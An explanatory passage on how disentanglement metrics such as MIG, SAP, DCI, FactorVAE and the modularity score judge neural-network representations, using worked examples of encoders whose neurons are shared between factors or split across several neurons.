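# How disentanglement metrics misjudge entangled representations: shared neurons and information spread over several neurons

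## What does it mean for a representation to be disentangled?

A neural network that processes images usually begins by turning each image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation. The part of the network that produces this list is the encoder. Each position in the list is a neuron (papers also write latent dimension, latent variable or code), whose value depends on the image. Researchers call a representation disentangled when separate neurons encode separate properties of the image, such as an object's colour, size and position. In an entangled representation, the value of a single neuron depends on several properties at once.

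Disentangled representations are appealing partly because people could interpret them. If one neuron held only colour, an engineer could read the colour from that neuron, or change it without altering the rest of the image. Researchers also hoped that disentangled representations would let a system learn new tasks from fewer examples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* but could not confirm this.

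The factors are the properties that vary from image to image. Researchers usually assume that some process picks a value for each factor and generates an image from those values. The encoder is meant to recover the values from the image. To score an encoder, researchers generally need images for which they know the value of every factor.

### A dataset of four pictures

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) uses a small example. Every image shows one object, which is either blue or yellow and either a square or a circle. The two factors, colour and shape, have two values each, so there are four kinds of image. Suppose all four are equally common.

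An encoder with two neurons could set neuron 1 to 0 for blue and 1 for yellow, and neuron 2 to 0 for a square and 1 for a circle. A yellow square becomes (1, 0). If the square turns blue, neuron 1 drops to 0 and neuron 2 stays at 0. This encoder satisfies strong disentanglement because exactly one neuron holds each factor, and that neuron holds nothing else.

Another encoder has three neurons. Neuron 1 holds colour as before, neuron 2 is 1 for squares and 0 for circles, and neuron 3 is 1 for circles and 0 for squares. A yellow square becomes (1, 1, 0) and a yellow circle (1, 0, 1). No neuron mixes colour with shape, but shape takes up two neurons, so this encoder satisfies only weak disentanglement. Weak disentanglement requires each neuron to hold at most one factor but allows a factor to occupy several neurons.

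An encoder with a single neuron can fail both definitions without losing any information about the factors. For example, the neuron could be 0 for a blue square, 1 for a yellow square, 2 for a blue circle and 3 for a yellow circle. Each value identifies one kind of image, but the single neuron depends on both color and shape.

Papers use different definitions of disentanglement. According to Mahon and colleagues, Yoshua Bengio's original wording from 2009 seems to allow several neurons per factor, while the common metrics assume one. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) describes much the same difference.

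### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

No single definition has won general acceptance, as Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) remark in *Measuring Disentanglement*, their review of the metrics. There is more agreement on three properties that a good representation might have. The names come from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*:

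- Modularity is the degree to which each neuron carries information about only one factor.
- Compactness is the degree to which only one neuron carries each factor.
- Explicitness is how well one can recover the factors from the whole representation.

In these terms, weak disentanglement requires modularity, and strong disentanglement also requires compactness. The two-neuron encoder for coloured shapes is modular, compact and explicit. The three-neuron encoder is modular and explicit but not compact, because two neurons encode shape.

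The one-neuron encoder is harder to classify. Its single neuron carries both shape and colour, so it is compact but not modular. Whether it is explicit depends on how complex a method we allow for recovering the factors. Shape is easy to recover because values below 1.5 are squares and values above are circles. Colour is harder because blue sits at 0 and 2 and yellow at 1 and 3, so no single cut separates them, although a four-entry lookup table would do it without error. Ridgeway and Mozer want a simple mapping, such as a linear one, from the neurons to the factor. By that standard, the encoder is explicit about shape but not about colour, even though it holds complete information about both.

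Explicitness also rules out representations that achieve modularity by leaving out a factor. Suppose neuron 1 encodes colour and neuron 2 is always 0. No neuron mixes two factors, but the representation doesn't encode shape at all. Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge that their modularity score cannot detect such an omission, so they report explicitness alongside it.

The terms vary between papers. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams independently arrived at nearly the same three properties in 2018 and named them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. "Disentanglement" can therefore mean modularity alone or all three properties together, and *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) openly uses it both ways. Informativeness and explicitness are usually treated as synonyms, but *DCI-ES* (2022), which extends the Eastwood and Williams framework, separates them.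 It defines informativeness as what a sufficiently powerful predictor can recover, while explicitness depends on how powerful the predictor has to be. In the one-neuron encoder, the two differ for the colour of the shapes.

### Entropy and mutual information

In the encoders so far, a neuron encodes a factor completely or not at all. In a trained encoder, a neuron may depend weakly on colour and even more weakly on shape, so a metric has to measure how strongly the neuron depends on each factor. Many metrics use mutual information, which is defined in terms of entropy.

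The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone looks. For a variable v whose values have probabilities p, it is

H(v) = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all the values and the result in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. In the coloured-shapes dataset colour behaves like a fair coin and so does shape, which makes 1 bit each and 2 bits for the pair.

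Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once one knows something else:

I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v | z)

Here H(v | z) is the average uncertainty about v that remains when z is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a second person calls out the result. If the caller is always right, no uncertainty remains and the call carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the caller guesses at random, the call carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the caller is right three times in four, whichever face came up, the remaining odds of three to one amount to 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the call carries 0.19 bits. An accuracy of 75%, halfway between guessing and certainty, therefore gives less than a fifth of the full bit. A caller who is always wrong also provides a full bit, because the listener can reverse the call. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence between two variables.

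The mutual information between a neuron and a factor can never exceed the factor's entropy. A factor with 32 equally likely values has an entropy of 5 bits, while one with two equally likely values has only 1 bit. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) therefore divide the mutual information by the factor's entropy before they compare factors.

The neurons of real encoders take continuous values, so researchers usually sort the values into bins and then count. Ridgeway and Mozer used 20 bins of equal width, while *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on pretraining for robots, uses 20 bins with equal numbers of values in each. Julka and colleagues caution that the estimate is sensitive to such choices.

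Most metrics start from a table with one row for each factor and one column for each neuron. Each entry measures how much that neuron, taken by itself, reveals about that factor. Some metrics fill the table with other quantities, such as the weight that a trained predictor places on each neuron, but the layout is the same. In bits, the three encoders for coloured shapes give these entries:

| Factor | Two-neuron encoder: neurons 1, 2 | Three-neuron encoder: neurons 1, 2, 3 | One-neuron encoder: neuron 1 |
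|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Shape | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

A neuron is modular if its column in the table has at most one entry above zero. The one-neuron encoder is not modular because its only column has two. Compactness depends on the rows, and the three-neuron encoder is not compact because of its row for shape. The table does not show explicitness, because each entry describes a single neuron and explicitness depends on all of them together.

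### The models and the images

The encoders that researchers score most often belong to variational autoencoders, or VAEs. An autoencoder joins an encoder to a decoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the image from the neuron values, and the two train together on images without any factor labels. In a VAE the encoder gives each neuron a mean and a spread instead of a fixed value, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training maximises

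E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

averaged over the images x. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well from the neuron values z. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q departs from a fixed reference distribution p, in which the neurons are independent of one another. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced, sets β higher. That pushes the neurons towards independence, at the price of blurrier reconstructions, as Kim and Mnih (2018) explain in *Disentangling by Factorising*. Their own FactorVAE, and the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues, add a penalty aimed more narrowly at statistical dependence between neurons.

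After training, researchers usually discard the spreads and use the means as the representation. This representation commonly has ten neurons, more than the number of factors in the usual test images, so some neurons should encode nothing.

None of these penalties guarantees a disentangled result. Locatello and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the model and the data, every disentangled solution has a thoroughly entangled counterpart that generates exactly the same distribution of images, so training on images alone cannot distinguish the two. Researchers therefore have to check afterwards whether a particular encoder is disentangled, using images whose factors they know.

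Three datasets recur in that work. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built *dSprites*, which contains 64 by 64 pixel images of flat white shapes. Burgess and Kim (2018) released the *3D Shapes Dataset*, usually written 3dshapes, which shows a solid object in a coloured room. Gondal and colleagues (2019) introduced MPI3D in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*. They photographed objects on the tip of a robot arm and also rendered the same scenes by computer, once crudely and once realistically.

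| Dataset | Images | Factors, with the number of values of each |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| 3dshapes | 480,000 | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 in each of three versions | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two rotations of the arm (40 each) |

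The dSprites documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but the colour is always white. Mahon and colleagues report that MPI3D has 103,680 images, a tenth of its actual size, apparently because they dropped a digit.

In all three datasets, every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, so the number of images is the product of the numbers in the last column. This also makes the factors statistically independent. Carbonneau and colleagues give fruit as a counterexample, because a fruit's colour depends on its type. A neuron that encoded only the type would still carry information about colour, so its column in the table of factors and neurons would look entangled because of the data, not the encoder. In the full dSprites, 3dshapes and MPI3D datasets, if a neuron carries information about two factors, a correlation in the data cannot be the reason.

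### Why researchers want a number

Before there were metrics, researchers judged disentanglement by eye. The standard method is the latent traversal, in which researchers encode an image, change the value of one neuron in small steps while holding the others fixed, and look at the decoder's output at each step. With the two-neuron encoder for coloured shapes, raising neuron 1 should turn a blue square yellow and change nothing else. If the square's corners also become rounder, the neuron is entangled.

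A traversal can expose an obvious failure, but Kim and Mnih consider it unfit for comparing methods. A fair comparison would need traversals from many starting images, random initialisations and points in training, and a person would have to judge every one, which is slow and subjective. Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, so anyone comparing methods has to train each of them many times. Their 12,000 models, with ten neurons each, would produce 120,000 strips of pictures even with a single starting image per model.

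A metric can score a representation without a person inspecting it, and the score can differ from what a person would have seen. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) tested several VAEs on images of simple flat shapes with five factors, using the metric that Higgins and colleagues had proposed along with the β-VAE. All the models scored almost perfectly, but in the traversals, generally only two neurons out of five had learnt anything well, and even those two might have been entangled.

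## How do the common metrics compute their scores?

The metric behind those near-perfect scores, usually called the BetaVAE metric, is one of the oldest. Carbonneau and colleagues sort disentanglement metrics into three families. Intervention-based metrics, such as BetaVAE, FactorVAE and IRS, hold some factors fixed and measure how the neurons vary. Predictor-based metrics, such as SAP and DCI, train models to predict the factors from the neurons. Information-based metrics, such as MIG and the modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer, estimate the mutual information between each factor and each neuron.

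### Scores that hold a factor fixed

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) proposed the BetaVAE score. To compute it, we pick a factor at random, such as size, and generate pairs of images that match in size but vary at random in every other factor. We encode the images, take the absolute difference between the two activations at each neuron, and average these differences over many pairs. The average should be smallest at the neurons that encode size. We repeat this many times with randomly chosen factors, then train a linear classifier to predict from the averaged differences which factor was fixed. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

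They chose a linear classifier because it is too simple to do the disentangling by itself. But the classifier can still reach 100% accuracy on an entangled encoder. For example, the one-neuron encoder for coloured shapes uses the values 0 to 3 for a blue square, a yellow square, a blue circle and a yellow circle. Two images of the same colour differ by 0 or 2, which averages to 1. Two images of the same shape differ by 0 or 1, which averages to 0.5. With enough pairs, a threshold of 0.75 identifies the fixed factor every time, although the neuron mixes colour and shape. Kim and Mnih found that the classifier can also identify a factor that the encoder ignores, by elimination, when the neurons for all the other factors differ between the paired images. Their example is a β-VAE that encodes position and size, ignores orientation and still scores 100%.

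Kim and Mnih's own metric, usually called FactorVAE, replaces the linear classifier with a majority vote. For each vote, one encodes a batch of images that share the value of one factor, divides each neuron's values by that neuron's standard deviation over the whole dataset, and finds the neuron that varies least. After many batches, each neuron is matched with the factor that was most often fixed when that neuron varied least. The score is the share of batches in which this matching gives the factor that was fixed. The one-neuron encoder scores only 50%, no better than chance, because its single neuron always varies least and can be matched with only one of the two factors.

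*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) introduced the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how far a neuron moves in the worst case when other factors change. For a neuron that should encode colour, one holds the colour at blue, changes the other factors, and records the largest movement in the neuron's average value. One repeats this for every colour, averages the maxima, rescales the result and subtracts it from 1, so that a neuron that only colour can move scores 1. Carbonneau and colleagues found that even a perfect representation scored below 1 when they sorted continuous factors into bins, because two values in the same bin still differ a little.

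### The mutual information gap

The other scores start from a table of factors and neurons. Suppose an encoder with three neurons nearly separates colour from shape, and that its mutual information with each factor, in bits, is:

| Factor | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Neuron 1 mostly encodes colour and neuron 2 mostly encodes shape, with a little leakage between them. Neuron 3 is almost empty.

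The mutual information gap, or MIG, of Chen and colleagues takes each factor in turn, finds the two neurons that carry the most information about it, and subtracts the second from the first:

MIG = (1/K) Σ [I(z_first; v) − I(z_second; v)] / H(v)

The sum runs over the K factors v. Colour and shape each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gap is (0.9 − 0.1)/1 = 0.8 for colour and (0.8 − 0.1)/1 = 0.7 for shape. MIG is their average, 0.75.

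Chen and colleagues subtract the second-largest entry in each row from the largest, rather than averaging the largest entries alone, for two reasons. First, if a second neuron also encodes colour, the representation is less compact than it could be. Second, the neurons might be rotated relative to the factors, so that each one holds a blend of colour and shape. In that case, two neurons might carry 0.5 bits each about colour, and the gap for colour would be 0.

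MIG's subtraction ignores all but the two neurons that carry the most information about a factor. Carbonneau and colleagues built one representation with two identical neurons for each factor and another with four, and MIG was 0.0 for both.

For a VAE, the score also depends on whether it is computed from each neuron's mean or from a random draw. Chen and colleagues defined MIG for random draws, but many later papers use the mean. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions and finds lower scores for random draws, because the added noise hides some of the information. Two MIG scores are comparable only if both use means or both use random draws.

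### Separated attribute predictability

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, use the same kind of gap but measure prediction instead of mutual information. They call their score separated attribute predictability, or SAP:

SAP = (1/K) Σ (S_first − S_second)

Here S measures how well a single neuron predicts the factor. For a continuous factor, S is the R² of a straight-line fit, the share of the factor's variation that the line explains. For a categorical factor, S is the accuracy of predicting the category from one or more cut-offs on the neuron's values, with every category counting equally. A neuron that hardly varies gets an S of 0.

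SAP detects fewer kinds of relationship than MIG because it fits a straight line. If a factor is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a neuron holds its square, the R² is 0, although the neuron's value determines the factor except for its sign.

Calculating accuracies from the mutual information in the example table requires an extra assumption, which is that errors are equally likely for both values of a factor, as with the coin caller. An entry of 0.9 bits then corresponds to an accuracy of 98.7%, 0.8 bits to 96.9% and 0.1 bits to 68.4%. The gaps are 0.303 for colour and 0.285 for shape, so SAP is 0.29. This is not directly comparable with the MIG of 0.75 because the scales differ. Predictions of a two-valued factor from a neuron that carries no information about it are still correct half the time, so even the two-neuron encoder that separates colour and shape perfectly would have a SAP of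 only 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues proposed SAP because the BetaVAE score disagreed with what they saw in latent traversals. On dSprites, one of their own models scored 98.7% on BetaVAE but only 0.19 on SAP. A β-VAE with β = 60 had a lower BetaVAE score, 95.7%, but a higher SAP, 0.55, and its traversals looked better disentangled. However, its reconstructions were hazy blobs, and the people who judged the traversals had also designed SAP.

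### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, report three numbers, together known as DCI. They train one predictor for each factor, with all the neurons as input, and measure how much each predictor relies on each neuron. These importances replace mutual information in the table.

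The way to compute a neuron's importance depends on the type of predictor. If the predictor is a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, the importance is the size of the neuron's weight. If it is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the importance reflects how often the trees split the data on the neuron's value. Mahon and colleagues report that the most common version now uses gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

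Completeness, C, measures compactness. For each factor, one divides the importances in its row by their sum, so that they form a set of shares p, and computes the entropy of those shares:

C(factor) = 1 − H(p) / log₂ d

where d is the number of neurons. If the predictor relies on a single neuron, the entropy is 0 and C is 1. If it relies equally on all of them, the entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ d, and C is 0. The overall C is the average over the factors.

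Suppose that the importances in the example happen to equal the entries of the table. With three neurons, log₂ d is 1.58.

- For colour, the shares are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Their entropy is 0.47 bits, so C is 1 − 0.47/1.58 = 0.70.
- For shape, the shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.92 bits, so C is 1 − 0.92/1.58 = 0.42.

The average is 0.56.

Disentanglement, D, measures modularity and works down the columns. For each neuron, one turns the importances in its column into shares q and computes

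D(neuron) = 1 − H(q) / log₂ K

With two factors, log₂ K is 1.

- Neuron 1 has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits, so D is 0.53.
- Neuron 2 has importances of 0.1 and 0.8. Divided by their sum they become 0.11 and 0.89, with an entropy of 0.50 bits, so D is 0.50.
- Neuron 3 matters only for shape, so D is 1.

The overall D is the average of the neurons' scores, weighted by each neuron's share of the total importance in the table. The columns add up to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the weights are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and D is 0.54. An unweighted average would be 0.68, because neuron 3, which has little importance, would count as much as the others.

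Informativeness, I, measures how well the predictors perform. Eastwood and Williams report it as a prediction error, so lower is better, which is easy to misread because higher is better for D and C. Carbonneau and colleagues reverse it so that higher is better. For factors scaled from 0 to 1, they report 1 − 6 × the mean squared error, because two independent numbers drawn uniformly from that range have an average squared difference of 1/6.

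D and C measure what a predictor uses, which can differ from what the neurons contain. When Carbonneau and colleagues gave every factor two identical neurons, the lasso used only one of each pair, so C was a perfect 1.0. A random forest used both, and C was 0.7. With four copies of each factor, C was still 1.0 with the lasso but 0.4 with the forest. If the copies share the importance equally, the formula for C gives 0.67 for two copies and 0.33 for four, given the eight neurons in these tests. The forest's scores are close to these values and, unlike MIG, distinguish two copies from four.

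The choice of predictor can also narrow the differences between models. Eastwood and Williams scored several models on 200,000 computer-generated images of a teapot, with five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. These were the average values of D:

| Model | D with lasso | D with random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, a classical linear method | 0.29 | 0.50 |
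| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| InfoGAN, an image generator | 0.75 | 0.91 |

InfoGAN led clearly when the predictor was a lasso, but it was only 0.01 ahead of the β-VAE when the predictor was a random forest. A DCI score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which predictor produced it.

### The modularity score

Ridgeway and Mozer also score each neuron separately, but they use mutual information and need no predictor. They compare the neuron's column with an ideal one, in which the largest entry stays as it is and all the others are zero. If m is the neuron's mutual information with a factor and θ is the largest such value, then

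modularity(neuron) = 1 − Σ m² / (θ² (K − 1))

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. A neuron that informs about one factor alone scores 1, and a neuron that informs equally about all of them scores 0. The overall score is the plain average over the neurons.

In the example, neuron 1 scores 1 − 0.1²/0.9² = 0.988, neuron 2 scores 1 − 0.1²/0.8² = 0.984 and neuron 3 scores 1. The average is 0.99, although D, which is supposed to measure the same property, was 0.54. The scores differ because modularity penalises a small amount of information about a second factor much less than D does. Neuron 1 has a ninth as much information about shape as about colour, and the modularity formula squares that ninth, which lowers the score by only about 1/80. D uses entropy, which rises steeply as soon as a second factor has any share, so D for the same neuron is only 0.53. Both scores are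 correct for the table, but a modularity of 0.99 is compatible with enough information about second factors to nearly halve D.

The plain average also gives weight to neurons that hold almost no information. Neuron 3 carries 0.1 bits and makes up a third of the modularity score, but only a twentieth of D. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the modularity score was too high in most of their experiments, and that it changed when a representation contained neurons for unmeasured factors.

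### Comparing neurons or comparing factors

The same encoder has now received five different scores:

| Score | Evidence | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | mutual information | neurons, for each factor | 0.75 |
| SAP | prediction from one neuron | neurons, for each factor | 0.29 |
| C | importances in a trained predictor | neurons, for each factor | 0.56 |
| D | importances in a trained predictor | factors, for each neuron | 0.54 |
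| Modularity | mutual information | factors, for each neuron | 0.99 |

The numbers differ partly because the scales differ, but the third column matters more. MIG, SAP and C are computed along the rows of the table. They measure compactness, which is whether one neuron stands out for each factor. D and the modularity score are computed down the columns and measure whether one factor stands out for each neuron. Each group can give a perfect score to an encoder that the other group would penalize.

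The three-neuron encoder from the first section has one neuron for colour and two that each encode shape. No neuron encodes both factors, so D and modularity are both 1. MIG is 0.5, the average of a gap of 1 for colour and 0 for shape. If the predictor relies equally on the two shape neurons, C is 0.68.

Adding a second neuron that is always 0 to the one-neuron encoder gives the opposite case. Neuron 1 carries a full bit about colour and a full bit about shape, while neuron 2 carries no information. Both gaps are 1, so MIG is 1, and C is also 1. But D is 0 because neuron 1 matters equally for both factors, and its modularity is also 0. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a high SAP cannot rule out such a neuron either. They expected correlated factors to be the cause in many cases, but the factors in the coloured-shapes dataset are independent.

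If an encoder has exactly as many neurons as factors and encodes every factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness, as Carbonneau and colleagues point out. No neuron holds more than one factor, so each factor must have a neuron to itself. Perfect compactness does not imply perfect modularity, as the encoder with the constant second neuron shows. Most trained encoders have more neurons than factors, so researchers usually need to measure both modularity and compactness.

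FactorVAE and IRS are closer to D and modularity. FactorVAE assigns each neuron to only one factor, and IRS measures how far other factors can move a neuron. Neither is designed to penalise spreading a factor over several neurons. BetaVAE fits neither group well, since its classifier can combine all the neurons freely. The later metrics MIG-sup and DCIMIG compute gaps down the columns. The mean correlation coefficient pairs neurons with factors one to one.

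These differences affect which model a researcher would pick. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets and ranked the models by each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were roughly reversed.

### Which scores are still in use

Several of these scores are still in use in 2026. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* computes MIG separately for each hidden variable in a synthetic dataset, so its results show which variables a model failed to separate. *GDLAM* reports modularity, MIG and DCI for models that learn about robot actions from video. Its factors are the seven numbers that describe an action, six for the robot's hand movement and one for its gripper. It defines DCI as D alone, so the score does not show whether an action factor is spread over many neurons.

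GDLAM's model scores 0.86 for modularity, 0.68 for MIG and 0.88 for DCI, while the best of five earlier models scores 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60. The modularity comparison is hard to interpret because GDLAM divides its own neurons into four groups but treats each earlier model as a single group. It adds up the information within each group and then applies the modularity formula to the groups. An earlier model with a separate neuron for each of the seven factors would be perfectly modular by Ridgeway and Mozer's definition, but would appear to mix all seven when scored as one group.

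## How can one neuron be matched to two factors and still score well?

MIG, SAP and C each score one factor at a time and then average the results. For colour, the calculation picks the neuron that carries the most information about colour. For shape, it considers all the neurons again, including the one picked for colour, so both factors can be matched to the same neuron. A matching in which two or more factors have the same neuron is a shared assignment. Mahon and colleagues identify the possibility of shared assignments as the first of two flaws in disentanglement metrics.

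MIG, SAP and C cannot detect a shared neuron because each depends on the sizes of the entries within a row of the table of factors and neurons, not on which columns they are in. In the two-neuron encoder that separates colour from shape perfectly, the row for colour is 1, 0 and the row for shape is 0, 1. Swapping the two entries in the row for shape makes both rows 1, 0. Neuron 1 then holds both factors and neuron 2 holds nothing, but all three scores stay the same.

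### One neuron that holds everything

It is easy to construct an encoder with this second table, although no one trained it. Let g1 and g2 be two independent factors that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

z1 = 2·g1 + g2

while z2 is random noise. This is the one-neuron encoder for coloured shapes again, with g1 as shape, g2 as colour and a useless second neuron.

The scores are the same as when the second neuron was always 0. MIG and C are 1, while D and the modularity of z1 are 0. If the classifier can use several cut-offs, SAP is 0.5, the same as for the perfect two-neuron encoder.

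Modularity is undefined for z2, because the formula divides by the neuron's largest mutual information, which is zero. In a finite sample, the estimates would not be exactly zero. If they were 0.002 bits for one factor and 0.001 for the other, z2 would have a modularity of 0.75, and the encoder's average would rise from 0 to 0.375. Researchers therefore have to remove empty neurons before they take the average.

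The same construction works for any number of factors. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) points out that a single neuron that captures all the information about every factor has a perfect MIG. In practice, using 20 bins limits a neuron to log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, too few for the 19.5 bits in the five factors of dSprites. But shape and size together need only 4.2 bits. If a neuron equaled 6 × shape + size, with the shapes numbered 0 to 2 and the sizes 0 to 5, its 18 values would fall into 18 different bins. Both gaps would be 1 as long as no other neuron carried information about shape or size.

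### Which metrics have the flaw?

Mahon and colleagues' statement that "all existing metrics simply relate each factor to the maximally informative variable" is true of MIG and SAP, but not of D or the modularity score. Those two start from a neuron and compare the factors it encodes, and both give the shared neuron 0. Reporting both kinds of score, as *GDLAM* does, would reveal the problem.

The weakness of MIG was also known before 2023. In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) distinguished two definitions of disentanglement used in earlier papers, which correspond to modularity and compactness. They concluded that MIG is a sound measure of compactness but can give high scores to representations that are not modular.

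The MIG of 1 for z1 = 2·g1 + g2 is correct, because each factor occupies a single neuron. But the score isn't evidence that each neuron holds only one factor, since z1 holds both.

Neither modularity nor D can detect a missing factor. If we swap the entries for neuron 2 in the table of the perfect two-neuron encoder, both neurons hold colour and neither holds shape, but D and modularity are still 1. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, using artificial encoders whose contents they controlled. D still indicated perfect disentanglement when the encoder had dropped nine of ten factors.

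### Two encoders that are both far from perfect

Mahon and colleagues do not use a neuron that holds everything. Their example is a weak encoder for the coloured shapes, whose first neuron takes these values:

| | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Circle | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 |

When neuron 1 is 1, the object is yellow 75% of the time and a circle 75% of the time. The neuron therefore predicts each factor with 75% accuracy, which corresponds to 0.189 bits of information. Since neuron 2 is noise, neuron 1 is the best neuron for both colour and shape.

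Now suppose a second encoder has the same first neuron and a second neuron that predicts shape with 70% accuracy (0.119 bits) but carries no information about colour. Mahon and colleagues argue that this encoder is better and that a metric should score it higher, but MIG scores it lower. The gap for colour is still 0.189, but the gap for shape shrinks to 0.189 − 0.119 = 0.070, so the average falls from 0.189 to 0.129.

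SAP falls as well. In the first encoder, both gaps are 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. In the second, the gap for shape is only 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, which lowers SAP to 0.15. With R² instead of accuracy, SAP would still fall, from 0.25 to 0.17.

Mahon and colleagues also state that DCI decreases, but this holds only for an average of D and C. There is no trained predictor in a made-up example, so they try three substitutes for its importances: the accuracies themselves, the accuracies adjusted for chance, and the mutual information. With mutual information, the table for the second encoder is:

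| Factor | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.189 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.189 | 0.119 |

Neuron 1 still carries equal information about both factors and has a D of 0. Neuron 2 carries information only about shape and has a D of 1. Neuron 2 holds 0.119 of the 0.496 bits in the table, so the weighted average of D is 0.24, compared with 0 for the first encoder.

C, by contrast, falls. In the first encoder it was 1, whether the factors were weighted or simply averaged. Here colour still depends on one neuron and scores 1, but shape scores only 0.04 because its shares, 0.61 and 0.39, are close to equal. The software library that Mahon and colleagues used weights each factor by its share of the total importance, which gives a C of 0.40. A plain average over the factors would give 0.52.

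The other two substitutes give the same pattern:

| Importance | D, first → second encoder | C, first → second encoder | Average of D and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 → 0.009 | 0.029 → 0.014 | 0.015 → 0.011 |
| Accuracy adjusted for chance | 0 → 0.29 | 1 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.32 |
| Mutual information | 0 → 0.24 | 1 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.32 |

The middle row rescales accuracy so that guessing (50%) becomes 0 and perfect accuracy becomes 1, which turns 75% into 0.5 and 70% into 0.4. Mahon and colleagues used 0.2 for the 70% neuron in this calculation, but 0.4 elsewhere in the same appendix. With 0.2, D would rise to 0.17 and C would fall to 0.50, so the directions do not change.

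D rises in every row, as Mahon and colleagues think a metric should. The average falls only because C falls by more than D rises. Eastwood and Williams kept D and C separate, and this example is a good reason to do so.

FactorVAE gives both encoders 50%, because with large batches neuron 1 varies least whichever factor is fixed. It penalises the shared neuron, but its score doesn't reflect the improvement in the second encoder. BetaVAE rises from 50%, the worst possible score, to 100%, even though neuron 2 is only 70% accurate in the second encoder. In the first encoder, the averaged differences are identical whether colour or shape is fixed. In the second, if neuron 2 is also 0 or 1, its average difference is 0.50 when colour is fixed and 0.42 when shape is fixed. With enough pairs, a linear classifier can separate these every time.

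### Is it wrong for MIG to fall?

One can defend MIG's lower score for the second encoder. The first encoder has all the information about shape in neuron 1. The second has it in both neurons, so it is less compact. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best neuron's mutual information to penalise this, so MIG should fall if it measures compactness.

Mahon and colleagues reply by counting the changes each encoder still needs before one neuron encodes only colour and another only shape. In the first encoder, neuron 2 has to start encoding shape and neuron 1 has to stop. In the second, neuron 2 already encodes shape to some extent, so the main remaining change is for neuron 1 to stop encoding it. They add that a metric should be able to rank two poor models, because one that works only on nearly perfect models is of little use for comparing most real ones.

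The disagreement is easier to judge if neuron 2 keeps improving while neuron 1 stays as it is:

| Accuracy of neuron 2 for shape | MIG | D, with mutual information as importance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.189 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.129 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| 85% | 0.195 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.73 |

As neuron 2 improves from noise, D rises throughout, but MIG falls until neuron 2 is as accurate as neuron 1 and regains its starting value only when neuron 2 reaches almost 85% accuracy. A researcher who chose the model with the higher MIG would therefore prefer a model whose second neuron is noise to any model whose second neuron is better than noise but below that accuracy.

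The defence of MIG is therefore right about what the score measures. But MIG alone can mislead someone who wants strong disentanglement and is choosing between weak models. Mahon and colleagues instead match all the factors at once, using each neuron at most once. The score they build on that matching rises from 0.25 to 0.45 in this example.

### Earlier repairs: MIG-sup and DCIMIG

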